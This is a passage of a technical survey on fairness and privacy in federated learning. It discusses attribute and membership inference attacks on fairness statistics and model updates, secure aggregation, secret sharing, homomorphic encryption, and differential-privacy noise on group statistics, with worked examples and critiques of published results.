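A federated server that measures the gap every round may also collect hundreds of values. However, it usually doesn't know the clients' records or the model's prediction for each person, so it cannot write down the equations. The danger is greater if the server, like the lender, measures fairness on test data that it holds without the group labels. Even then, the server might need more models than the experiment used, because models from successive rounds may vary less than the experiment's random variants.

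### Fairness as a clue to the labels

Knowing that a finished model is fair can also help an attacker. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who has the whole training table except the sensitive attribute, plus the model's prediction for each person. The attacker trains another model to guess each person's group, using similar data on other people that includes the attribute. The attacker then changes as few of these guesses as possible, starting with the least certain, until they agree with the target model's known fairness.

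For example, suppose the target model approves men and women at the same rate, but it approves 70% of the people the attacker first labelled as men and 30% of those labelled as women. Some of these guesses must be wrong. Many of the errors are probably high-income women whom the attacker took for men, so relabelling the least certain of the approved "men" as women is likely to correct more errors than it creates.

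The table shows the share of people whose group the attacker identified correctly when the target model satisfied statistical parity almost exactly. In the last column, the attacker did not know which fairness measure the model satisfied and had to estimate it from the extra data. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Data and sensitive attribute | First guesses (%) | Corrected with known fairness (%) | Corrected with estimated fairness (%) |
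|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 81.4 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Public health insurance in Texas, age | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Incomes in Texas, race | 71.5 | 76.4 | 75.4 |

In the Texas income data, the correction identified the race of about 2,200 more people out of some 45,000. Keeping the fairness measure secret made little difference. A second set of experiments varied the strictness of the fairness requirement. Stricter requirements leaked more, with the share of correct guesses rising by up to six points. Equal opportunity leaked much less than statistical parity because it concerns only people with a positive outcome, who are a minority in these data. Under equal opportunity, the share of correct guesses on Adult rose only from 80.5% to 80.7%.

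Most of the attacker's success came from the other columns, as the first guesses show. Like the lender's developers, this attacker also has far more data than an ordinary federated server, so the result matters more for organisations that already share records but keep the sensitive attribute separate. A penalty that works well gives such an attacker slightly more information about group membership.

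### Traits visible in model updates

Even if every group statistic is hidden, the server in ordinary FedAvg still sees the model updates. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such updates reveal traits of the speaker. In its simulation, each client adapts a speech recognition model to one recording. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees the model before and after adaptation but has neither the recording nor any other data about the speaker.

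The attacker first adapts copies of the same model to public recordings of people with known traits. It then compares summary statistics of the client's model with the averages for each group of known speakers and picks the closest match. The table shows the share of correct guesses between two possible answers for three widely used speech models.

| Trait | Wav2Vec2 (%) | HuBERT (%) | Whisper (%) |
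|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 64 | 63 | 46 |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Native or non-native English accent | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| With or without dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59 | 76 | 81 |
| Calm or angry | 52 | 67 | 83 |

The results for gender are close to what guessing would give, although gender is one of the easiest traits to recognise in a recording. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had already learned from many men and women. A voice unlike those in the training data changes the model more and in more distinctive ways.

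To test this explanation, they had the attacker infer which of ten accents a speaker had from Wav2Vec2's updates. It correctly identified at least 90% of the speakers with each accent. They then trained the shared model on 137 more recordings with these accents before the clients adapted it, and the attacker's accuracy fell to 20% or less for all ten accents. But the attack still worked for five other accents that the extra recordings did not cover. It identified all the Japanese, Polish and Macedonian speakers, 93% of the Italian speakers and 79% of the German speakers.

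Training a model on broad data may not be enough to hide group membership. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual speech and still leaked whether a speaker had a non-native accent. Sending only part of the model may not help either, since Al-Ali and colleagues could infer age from the parameters of any single layer of Wav2Vec2's encoder.

The tests are small and favour the attacker. In the accent and age tests, everyone read the same English sentence, and the dysarthria test had only 15 speakers. A real phone would usually train on many different sentences, which could make group membership harder to infer, although a larger sample of someone's speech could also make it easier. The attack also needs each client's own update, which secure aggregation would hide.

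*RESFL* uses a similar test for attribute inference from updates. It trains the attacker on data kept separate from the training and test data, and balances the groups in the attacker's data. Without this balance, an attacker could seem successful by always guessing the larger group.

### Fairness levels and membership inference

Knowing how fair a model is can also help an attacker infer whether a record was in its training data, which is called membership inference. In the attack by Bendoukha and colleagues, the attacker knows the target model's fairness level and can query the model. The attacker generates synthetic records with adjustable bias and uses them to train imitations of the target, known as shadow models. Because the attacker knows which records were used to train each shadow model, they can learn how a model's predictions differ between its training records and new ones. They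 then look for the same difference in the target's predictions.

Bendoukha and colleagues tested 50 versions of the attack on a classifier trained on Adult. When the shadow models' equal opportunity gap matched the target's, the attack's accuracy rose from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.63. This is a rise of 13 percentage points, or 26% of the initial value, although they describe it as "around 19%". They report a 15% improvement for the statistical parity gap.

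The attack does not reveal which group a person belongs to, but the presence of their record in the training data can itself be sensitive, for example if all the records come from patients at an HIV clinic. The experiment does not test what a federated server could learn from separate fairness scores for each client.

In a related experiment, Bendoukha and colleagues trained a shared model for 200 rounds with two clients, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. The model's confidence in its predictions was strongly correlated with whether a record came from the client with the larger weight. Its predictions for the other client's records looked almost the same as those for records it had never seen. A server that knows the weights could therefore concentrate on the most exposed clients.

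This is a potential drawback of any method that gives extra weight to badly served clients, because the model may fit their records more closely. However, the experiment used far more unequal weights than most penalties would produce. For example, GIFAIR-FL caps λ so that a group's total weight can at most double.

### Higher risks for minorities

Bendoukha and colleagues cite two studies in which privacy attacks were around 20% more successful against minority groups. A likely reason is that a model with few examples from a group fits each one more closely, instead of learning a pattern that many people share.

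Group statistics also put members of smaller groups at greater risk, because each member has more effect on the group's average and that effect is harder to hide by rounding. In the lender example, approving one more Black applicant changed the gap by 10 points, compared with 1.1 points for a White applicant. A smaller minority also makes everyone's labels easier to recover. By the formula of Hamman and colleagues, recovering them takes about a fifth as many gaps with a minority of 10 in a population of 1,000 as with a minority of 100.

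The speech experiments suggest a similar problem for the updates themselves. Speakers whose accents are missing from the training data are likely to get poor results from a speech model, so they have much to gain from a penalty on performance gaps, but their updates also reveal their accents most clearly. Fairness and privacy may not conflict in the long run in this case, because better coverage of accents in the training data made them harder to infer. But the first speakers with a new accent would have to take part before the model had learned from anyone with that accent.

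### Evidence that fairness training weakens some attacks

Fairness training can also make a finished model reveal less about group membership. If the model satisfies statistical parity, an attacker who sees only a prediction should learn little about the person's group. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) found that two fairness methods protect against attribute inference from a model's outputs, although they make the model less useful. One trains the model against a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute. The other, called exponentiated gradient, repeatedly changes how much different errors count during training.

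Ferry and colleagues also used exponentiated gradient, but found that fairness helped their attacker. The results are compatible because the attackers use different information. When Ferry and colleagues made the fairness requirement stricter, the accuracy of their attacker's first guesses hardly changed, which indicates that the predictions contributed little to those guesses. The attacker improved on them by using the fact that approval rates had to match across the whole table. Fairness can therefore protect a person from an attacker who sees only that person's prediction, while helping an attacker who has everyone's records.

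Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, studies distribution inference, in which an attacker works out a general property of the training data, such as the share of women. In the experiments, a model learns from only one of two demographic groups, and the attacker tries to tell which. The defence finetunes the model on data from the other group and penalises the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. On US census income data, this reduced the accuracy difference that the attacker exploits from about 15% to under 4%.

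Naidu also proves that the attacker's advantage is at most Δ · W, where Δ is the larger of the two gaps and W, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two possible training sets differ in group composition. If each set contains only one group, W is 1, so a Δ of 5 points limits the advantage to 5 points. But the proof covers only attackers who look at how often the model makes positive predictions, and a server that sees model updates has much more information than that. The experimental result is also hard to attribute to the penalty alone, because the defence adds data from the missing group.

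The evidence on membership inference is mixed. Naidu cites a finding by Chang and Shokri that fairness constraints can make membership inference easier in some settings. Bendoukha and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues in which most of the standard attacks tested were considerably less accurate against fair classifiers. These attacks all target trained models, so resistance to them does not protect a user whose phone sends their group to the server during training.

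## Computing group totals with secure aggregation and encryption

Several cryptographic methods let a server obtain the totals for a fairness penalty without seeing each client's numbers. They differ in whom the clients have to trust and in how much computation and communication they require.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three phones take part and a server compares the losses of two groups. Phones A and C belong to group 1 and have losses of 0.30 and 0.50. Phone B belongs to group 2 and has a loss of 0.90. Each phone multiplies its loss by 100 to get a whole number, then writes that number in its group's slot and 0 in the other. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000.

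Each pair of phones then agrees on two random masks, one per slot, that cancel in the sum. A and B agree on 412 and 705, A and C on 138 and 926, and B and C on 659 and 243.

| Phone | True slots | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 0 | + (412, 705) + (138, 926) | 580, 631 |
| B | 0, 90 | − (412, 705) + (659, 243) | 247, 628 |
| C | 50, 0 | − (138, 926) − (659, 243) | 253, 831 |
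| Sum | 80, 90 | 0, 0 | 80, 90 |

The empty slots look as random as the full ones, so the server cannot tell which group a phone is in.

If C's battery dies before it sends its message, the masks it shares with A and B stay in the sum and make the total useless. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them, a threshold set in advance, are combined. The phones give each other pieces of their masks in advance. When one drops out, the others send the server the pieces it needs to remove the missing phone's masks.

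But C's message may only be late, in which case the server could remove the recovered masks and read it. Each phone therefore adds another mask of its own. The other phones will help the server recover either C's shared masks or C's own mask, but never both. If the server is honest but curious, recovery must require pieces from more than half of the phones. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the server may falsely report which phones dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read some phones' memory. The phones still depend on the server to relay their encryption keys correctly at the start, because they have no other way to check whose keys they are receiving.

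### A loss penalty without a list of groups

GIFAIR-FL, as published, needs a list that assigns each client to a group. The version below is not in the paper by Yue and colleagues, but it follows from their formula for a client's multiplier,

1 + λ r / (p_k |A|),

where r is the rank value of the client's group, |A| is the group's size and p_k is the client's share of the examples. The server can work out r and |A| from group totals. The client knows its own group and can calculate p_k once it knows the total number of examples, which is also a sum. A round then has these steps:

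1. Each client puts its loss in its group's loss slot and a 1 in its group's count slot, fills the other slots with zeros and masks them all.
2. The server adds up the messages, divides each group's total loss by its count and ranks the groups.
3. The server broadcasts every group's size and rank value along with the model.
4. Each client looks up its own group, calculates its multiplier and trains with it.

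In the earlier example with four groups of ten clients and λ = 0.05, a client in the group with the second-highest loss calculates 1 + 0.05 / (10/40) = 1.2, the same value as in the original method. Every client has to receive the values for all groups, because a client that asked for only one group's values would reveal its own group.

The clients must also mask their model updates, which can reveal traits such as a speaker's accent. The multiplier adds another clue. In this example, it is 1.6 for the group with the highest loss and 0.4 for the group with the lowest, so the same gradient changes the model four times as much on a phone in the first group as on a phone in the second. Masking works here because each client applies the multiplier itself and the server only has to average the updates.

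For four groups, this adds eight numbers to a message that may contain millions. Clients learn the size and rank of every group, which GIFAIR-FL is designed to hide from them. Setting λ is also harder, because its upper limit depends on the smallest value of p_k |A|. The server cannot get that value from a sum, so it would have to assume a minimum number of examples per client. If only some clients take part in a round, the server also has to estimate the full group sizes from that sample.

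The same approach works for FedGFT and bounded group loss, which also need only sums, but not for function tracking, which needs lists of individual scores.

### PrivFairFL: counts split among several servers

*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) divides each client's numbers among several servers. Suppose a phone has to report a 1, meaning its owner belongs to the protected group. It splits the 1 into random shares of 47, 88 and 66, which add up to 201, or 1 modulo 100. One server gets 47 and 88, another gets 88 and 66, and the last gets 66 and 47. Each server lacks one share, which could be any number, so its two shares reveal nothing about the 1, although any two servers could recover it by combining their shares.

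The servers can add numbers in this form without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. PrivFairFL uses both operations to calculate weights for the training examples:

1. Each phone shares its owner's group, coded as T = 1 or 0, and its numbers of positive and negative examples.
2. For each outcome, the servers add T times the phone's count to the protected group's total and (1 − T) times the count to the other group's total. They perform the same operations for every phone, so the running time does not reveal T.
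3. The servers jointly generate random noise and add it to the four totals. No server learns the noise or the exact totals.
4. They publish a weight for each combination of group and outcome, equal to the sum of all four noisy totals divided by four times that combination's total.

If the totals are 400, 300, 200 and 100, the weights are 0.625, 0.83, 1.25 and 2.5, so each combination has a total weight of 250. The clients keep these weights fixed throughout training, whereas a penalty changes with the model's actual gap.

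PrivFairFL can instead adjust the finished model by choosing a different decision cut-off for each group. The phones share their predictions, true outcomes and groups, and the servers count the errors for each group at 1,001 possible cut-offs. This approach usually worked better in the experiments on advertisement responses and MovieLens film ratings. The table gives averages over three runs with ε = 1.

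| Method | Advertising, accuracy (%) | Advertising, equal opportunity gap (points) | MovieLens, accuracy (%) | MovieLens, equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.0 | 8.9 | 59.0 | 8.1 |
| Training with privacy noise only | 85.2 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 2.6 |
| Weights, with noise added by each client | 83.5 | 3.6 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
| Weights, with secret sharing | 83.6 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
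| Cut-offs, with secret sharing | 85.2 | 0.8 | 58.5 | 0.6 |

On MovieLens, secret sharing did no better than letting each client add its own noise, and both left a larger gap than noisy training without any fairness method.

Calculating the weights took 0.02 seconds with three servers that follow the protocol, and about 3.6 seconds with two servers that might cheat. Choosing cut-offs for the advertising data took 2.2 hours with the three servers and nearly 14 days with the two. Pentyala and colleagues consider even the longest times acceptable, but their experiments had at most 109 clients. The two-server version keeps data private as long as one server is honest, whereas the three-server version loses privacy if any two servers collude.

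The noise protects only one training example at a time, and a person may have many. If a phone holds 100 ratings, changing its owner's group moves all 100 from one group's totals to the other's, while the average size of the noise at ε = 1 is only about 1. The guarantee for the owner's group is therefore at least 100 times weaker than the stated ε. No single server can read the phone's group, but someone who knew the other clients' counts could probably infer it from the published weights.

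The model updates need separate protection. In PrivFairFL, one server can average them in the ordinary way and see each client's update, or all the servers can average them using secret sharing. *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a private way to calculate group fairness measures, which is closer to what a penalty needs.

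### SaFer-FL: counts through a single server

Finding several organisations that will run servers and not collude is difficult. El Bacha, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning*, collect similar counts with only one server. A trusted dealer first gives every client a secret key and gives the server a key that unlocks only the sum of their messages. Each client then sends six protected numbers, made up of four counts of its positive and negative examples in each of two groups and two flags for its own group. The server adds them up once, before training, and returns weights like PrivFairFL's. During training, the clients use the weights, add noise to their models and send the noisy models with the same protection.

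In the published algorithm, the noise applies only to the models and not to the counts, so the server learns the exact totals. The privacy guarantee therefore does not cover the counts, although El Bacha and colleagues write that the noise "gives the entire pipeline a formal ϵ-DP guarantee". Clients can also work out the exact proportions of the totals from the four weights, because each weight is inversely proportional to a total.

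El Bacha and colleagues also say that their method needs no trusted curator, but the clients still have to trust the dealer to delete the keys, or at least not to share them with the server. Although the dealer never receives any data, it creates every key, and the server could use those keys to read each client's counts and noisy models. The clients could avoid relying on a dealer by generating the keys together, which El Bacha and colleagues mention as an option for secure aggregation in general.

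The flags appear to be unnecessary. The server uses them to calculate a new numerator for the weights, which is meant to prevent the larger group from dominating. But the numerator is the same in all four weights, and each client divides its weighted loss by the sum of its weights, so the numerator cancels out. SaFer-FL could train the same model without the flags, collecting only four numbers per client.

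This division also means that the weights can shift influence between the sexes only within clients that have records from both. If all the records on a phone come from one woman, the weights balance her positive and negative examples but cannot give her more influence than a man.

The experiments compared women and men, using 75 MovieLens users and COMPAS records divided among 20 artificial clients.

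| Method | MovieLens, accuracy (%) | MovieLens, equal opportunity gap (points) | COMPAS, accuracy (%) | COMPAS, equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.4 | 9.1 | 70.8 | 12.1 |
| SaFer-FL without noise | 62.0 | 0.03 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 10 | 61.2 | 2.0 | 69.4 | 3.5 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 5 | 59.8 | 3.6 | 68.8 | 2.9 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 58.8 | 0.1 | 68.0 | 7.0 |

Without noise, the weights nearly closed the gap on MovieLens and greatly reduced it on COMPAS, with little loss of accuracy. The small MovieLens gap at ε = 1 is weaker evidence that the weights work, because about 58% of the ratings are positive, and a model that always predicted a positive rating would be about 58% accurate and have no gap.

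The comparison with PrivFairFL is also weak. The accuracy and gaps that El Bacha and colleagues list for PrivFairFL on MovieLens are identical to those Pentyala and colleagues published for training with noise, so they should not be compared with SaFer-FL's results without noise. El Bacha and colleagues do not report running times, but they state that part of each client's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, which is manageable for 75 clients but not for millions of phones.

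### FairFed with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives what the same calculation would have given on the original numbers. Bendoukha and colleagues use it for FairFed, which gives more weight to clients whose local gap is close to the global gap. The scheme they use, CKKS, can add and multiply with small rounding errors but cannot divide.

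They start from a version of FairFed in which a client's weight shrinks exponentially with the distance between its local gap F_k and the global gap F. CKKS cannot easily calculate this, so they replace it with 1 − β (F_k − F)², where β sets the strength of the rule. With β = 1, a distance of 0.10 gives a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.90, and a distance of 0.90 gives 0.19 instead of 0.40. The new rule therefore penalises small differences less and large ones more.

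1. The clients jointly create a public key for encryption and divide the secret key among themselves, so that t of them have to cooperate to decrypt anything.
2. In each round, every client encrypts its model and its local gap and sends them to the server.
3. The server calculates the encrypted weights, multiplies each model by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The server returns the encrypted sum of the weighted models and the encrypted sum of the weights. At least t clients decrypt both together, and each client then does the division itself.

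For example, if one model parameter is 2 at a client with weight 0.99 and 4 at a client with weight 0.75, the server calculates the weighted sum, 4.98, and the total weight, 1.74, in encrypted form. The clients decrypt both and divide to get the weighted average, 2.86.

The server does not see any client's model, gap or weight, and it does not see the finished model unless a client shares it. It has access to the global gap, which the calculations treat as an unencrypted number. Decryption requires at least t clients, so t clients colluding with the server could decrypt any single client's model and gap. Raising t makes such collusion harder but slows the set-up. With 100 clients, the set-up took between 3 seconds and about 11 minutes, depending on t and the key size.

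Bendoukha and colleagues trained models with ten clients for 300 rounds, and the clients also reduced bias in their own data. On Adult, accuracy was 79% to 81% and the equal opportunity gap between Black and White people was 0.5 to 4.9 points, depending on how the data were divided, but the statistical parity gap was as high as 12.6 points. On COMPAS, accuracy was 65% to 66% and the equal opportunity gap between women and men was 3.5 to 7.0 points. On FairFace, a set of face photographs, accuracy was 93% to 94% and the gap was 1.0 to 2.0 points, compared with 95% and 3.1 points for training on pooled data. Bendoukha and colleagues attribute a slight loss of accuracy to the encryption's rounding errors, but the cause is uncertain because they compare their results with earlier ones from different experiments, not with the same training without encryption.

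Encryption added about 5% to the running time on Adult and COMPAS and 2% on FairFace, where local training takes much longer. It adds far more to communication, because every client that helps to decrypt has to send its part to all the others. An unencrypted copy of the two-million-parameter FairFace model takes about 8 MB. By Bendoukha and colleagues' formula, ten clients would exchange about 2.7 GB per round to decrypt it, which hospitals could manage but phones could not. Their table of data volumes is labelled in gigabytes, but by the same formula the figures are megabytes.

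Masks work with this kind of weighting if each client applies its own weight before masking. Clients do this in the original algorithm by Ezzeldin and colleagues, where each one calculates its weight and multiplies its model by it. Bendoukha and colleagues argue that masks are unsuitable because they no longer cancel once the server multiplies the messages by different weights. For example, if two clients use masks of +40 and −40 and the server applies weights of 0.99 and 0.75, 9.6 is left over. This objection applies only when the server does the weighting. The advantage of encryption over masks is that the server doesn't see the finished model.

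They also treat the rounding errors as privacy noise, but this adds little protection. Their estimates of ε for Adult range from 5.9 to over 100, and even at 5.9, one person's data can make an outcome about 370 times as likely.

### What exact totals still reveal

Masks, secret sharing and encryption hide the individual messages, but the totals can still reveal group membership. In the example with three phones, group 2's total is B's loss. The server doesn't know that the loss is B's, but someone who knows that B is the only member of group 2 does. If 50 phones take part and the counts are 50 and 0, the server learns everyone's group.

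The server can also compare rounds. Suppose 100 phones take part in one round and 99 of them in the next.

| Total | 100 phones | Same phones without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in group 1 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Phones in group 2 | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Sum of losses in group 2 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 0.8 |

The missing phone's owner is in group 2, and the phone's loss was about 0.8 if the model hardly changed between the rounds.

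The attack can work even when no two rounds differ by only one phone. Suppose group 1 has one member among A and B, one among B and C, and two among A and C. Then A and C must be in group 1 and B in group 2. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that the usual guarantee covers only one round, and that a server can isolate individual models by combining several rounds. Group membership is easier to isolate than a model because it stays the same from round to round. The attack is less practical when phones rarely take part twice and have no lasting identifier. In SaFer-FL, clients register by name, but the server counts them only once. A second count after a new client joined would reveal that client's numbers.

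*Securing Secure Aggregation* proposes choosing participants so that the server can at best recover the sum for a fixed number of clients. If that number were ten, a count of four clients in one group and six in the other would leave each person's group uncertain, but a count of all ten in one group would reveal everyone's membership.

If 99 of 100 clients collude with the server by sharing their data, the server can subtract their contributions from the total and learn the last client's group. No protocol that outputs exact totals can prevent this, so hiding one client's group from everyone else requires adding noise to the totals.

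### Clients who lie about their group

Masks also make false reports harder to detect. Suppose group 1 has 800 phones with an average loss of 0.30 and group 2 has 200 phones with an average loss of 0.50. If one phone adds 200 to group 1's loss slot, group 1's average appears to be 0.55. This is higher than group 2's average, so group 2 loses the extra weight it should get.

A range proof can limit such attacks by showing that a hidden number lies within set bounds without revealing the number. Ali and colleagues have each institution prove that its counts lie between zero and its number of records. If phones had to prove that their losses were at most 5, 35 dishonest phones in group 1 would be needed to reverse the ranking in this example. But a range proof cannot detect a phone that reports a plausible loss in the wrong group's slot.

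Neither SaFer-FL nor the encrypted version of FairFed deals with dishonest clients. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which a client makes the shared model less fair while keeping it accurate. Under FairFed, the attack increased the gap on Adult by 16.7% when the records were divided at random and by 46.4% when divided by attribute.

Fairis gives each client a weight proportional to η − F_k, where F_k is the absolute local gap and η is slightly above 1, so a client with a larger gap always gets less weight. On credit data from Taiwan, this reduced the weight of an attacker with near-normal accuracy by 41% to 54% compared with a control that ignored dataset size. But it works only if clients report their gaps honestly, since an attacker that reports a gap of zero gets the highest possible weight. Trivedi and colleagues note that preventing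 this would require proof that the client calculated its gap correctly, and that confirming who sent the message is not enough. Even such a proof would not show that the group labels in the client's records are true.

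## Adding noise to group labels and group statistics

Random noise can prevent exact totals from exposing someone's group. Each phone can randomise its own report, or the phones can report truthfully and let a trusted party or protocol add noise to the total. Adding noise to the total distorts the result far less, but it requires keeping the exact total secret.

### Counting a minority of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 phone owners belong to a minority, and the server counts the minority with ε = 1. In randomised response, each phone reports its owner's true group with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 and the other group with probability 0.27. Members of the minority are e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to report "minority" as other people, which is the most that ε = 1 allows.

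On average, the server receives 731 true reports of "minority" and 2,420 false ones. It can correct for the false ones because the probability that a phone flips its label is known. If R phones report "minority", the estimated number of minority phones is (R − 2,689) / 0.462, which is 1,000 for the expected R of 3,151. But R varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 44, and dividing by 0.462 gives the estimate a standard error of about 96.

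Adding noise to the total starts from the exact count. One person changes that count by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough. (Laplace noise is usually close to zero, and larger values are exponentially rarer.) At ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4, or 0.14% of the minority, compared with 9.6% for randomised response. With a hundred times as many phones, the standard error of randomised response would be 960, while the standard deviation of the noise on the total would still be 1.4.

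With secure aggregation, the phones can add noise to the total without trusting the server. For example, if each of 10,000 phones adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to its masked message, the total has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The usual formula requires about 4.8 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise on each message would hide almost nothing by itself, so this works only if the masks stay secure. When phones drop out, the total loses their noise, so the others have to add a little more than the minimum.

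### Measuring a gap with noisy labels

Randomised labels also mix the groups. In the example, only 23% of the phones that report "minority" have an owner in the minority. If the minority's average loss is 0.60 and the majority's is 0.20, the phones reporting "minority" have an average loss of 0.29 and the others 0.22, so the gap appears to be 0.08 instead of 0.40. The server can correct this too, but a loss near 0.60 still suggests that the phone's owner is in the minority, whatever label the phone reports.

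Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, therefore randomise both the group and the performance value:

1. The phone expresses the model's performance as a number v between −1 and 1, and randomises its owner's group label.
2. If the label has flipped, the phone replaces v with 0, so that it does not shift the other group's average.
3. It rounds v to 1 with probability (1 + v)/2 and otherwise to −1, which gives v on average.
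4. It randomly flips the sign of the result and sends it with the label.

The server adds up the signs for each label and corrects for the flips, using group sizes that it already knows. Phones with flipped labels add random error to the other group's average but don't bias it. In the example, 2,420 phones from the majority add error to an average meant for 1,000 people.

The table applies Juarez and Korolova's error formula to 10,000 phones that keep both the label and the sign with probability 0.73. The last column instead shows the error from adding Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each group's total performance. Both calculations assume that the group sizes are known.

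| Size of the minority | Error in its count, randomised response | Error in the gap, noise on each phone | Error in the gap, noise on the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 96 (1.9%) | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 96 (9.6%) | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 96 (96%) | 1.55 | 0.03 |

If the scale from −1 to 1 represents accuracies from 0% to 100%, an error of 0.17 is about 8 percentage points. The server therefore could not reliably distinguish a 10-point gap from no gap with a minority of 1,000, and the measurement is useless with a minority of 100. Juarez and Korolova likewise find that the error grows rapidly for minorities of less than 1%.

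The privacy guarantee is also weaker than stated, because one inequality in the proof is reversed. A minority phone with v = 1 sends "minority, +1" with probability 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53, and a majority phone sends it with probability 0.27 / 2 ≈ 0.13. The ratio is about 4, so the true ε is 1.38 instead of 1. To reach ε = 1, phones would have to flip their labels more often, and the error for a minority of 1,000 would rise from 0.17 to about 0.21.

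Juarez and Korolova conclude that the method suits very large deployments. They calculate that keeping the error below 0.01 with 99% probability requires an ε of at least 1.86 for ten million phones and 0.63 for 100 million. Their formula gives these figures when the two groups are equal in size. The same flaw makes both figures too low, and the true values are about 2.4 and 0.9.

A penalty requires measuring the gap in every round, which reveals more about people than a single measurement. If a phone randomised its label again in each of 25 rounds, it would report the true group about 18 times, so the server's operator could soon work out the group if the reports could be linked. The phone can avoid this by randomising the label once and reusing the result, but its performance value changes as the model improves, so it can't reuse a noisy version of that value. If noise is added to the total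 instead, dividing an ε of 1 equally over 250 rounds leaves 0.004 per round, and the Laplace noise on a count would then have a standard deviation of about 350. More precise accounting of the privacy loss lowers this considerably. Choosing phones at random also helps, since most people then miss most rounds.

### Why clipping and noise cost small groups more

The model updates need noise as well. The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each example, clips the gradients by shortening any that are longer than a maximum length S to that length, sums them, and adds noise proportional to S. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups and for groups whose data are complex.

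Their clearest experiment used handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. A model trained normally recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. A model trained with clipping and noise at ε = 6.23 recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on eights only to 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them.

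A model that has seen few eights makes larger errors on them, which produce longer gradients. In ordinary training, the average gradient for eights initially had a length of 12, while those for the other digits were below 3. With S = 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 12 by eleven-twelfths, but one of length 3 by only two-thirds. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three eights, compared with about 28 of each other digit. The clipped gradients of the eights therefore add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 is added to each of the model's 431,000 parameters. The small clipped steps would still accumulate over time if there were no noise, and the eights' gradients would be long enough to outweigh the noise if they were not clipped.

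Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε. Group size was not the only factor, since a model trained on photographs of plants and animals remained accurate on reptiles even though they were relatively rare. In a federated test with 80,000 Reddit users, which did not compare demographic groups, the private language model did worse than the ordinary one for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, because it favoured very common words.

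Clipping can also cancel a fairness penalty that gives some clients more weight. Suppose the penalty multiplies a badly served person's gradient by 1.6. A gradient of length 12 becomes 19.2, and clipping then reduces it to 1, as it would have without the penalty. If the multiplication comes after clipping, one person can contribute 1.6 instead of 1, and the noise for everyone has to rise by 60% to give the same privacy guarantee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov similarly note that methods which oversample or overweight a group cannot simply be combined with DP-SGD.

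The protection can also differ between groups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) measured each group's actual privacy risk under differentially private training. Groups that contributed more to training were at higher risk, especially in simpler models, although the formal ε was the same for everyone.

### FPFL: noise on the sum of group statistics

FPFL, the method by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, sets a limit on the gap and collects everything it needs for that limit in one noisy sum. Each selected phone fills a vector with the gradient of its loss and three items for every group: the sum of the model's errors on that group, the gradient of that sum, and the number of records. With two groups, the vector is about three times as long as the model. A round then has these steps:

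1. The phone clips the whole vector to a length of C.
2. A secure protocol adds up the vectors and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of Cσ to every number, where σ depends on ε, δ and how often people take part.
3. The server divides each group's errors by its number of records and compares this rate with the rate for everyone.
4. For each group a, it calculates the violation g_a, which is the difference between the two rates minus a tolerance α, or zero if the difference is within the tolerance.
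5. It raises the group's multiplier, λ_a ← λ_a + γ g_a, and then takes a step that lowers the loss and the violations, in which group a's violation has the weight λ_a + c g_a.

The extra term c g_a damps the swings that an ordinary multiplier can cause. On Adult, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues set the tolerance α = 0.02, γ = 0.01 and c = 2. If a group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.12, g_a is 0.10. The multiplier then rises by only 0.001, but the damping term immediately adds 0.2 to the weight. When the difference shrinks to 0.03, the damping term adds only 0.02. In this version the multiplier never falls, because g_a is never negative, but once the difference is within the tolerance, the penalty has no gradient and stops affecting the model.

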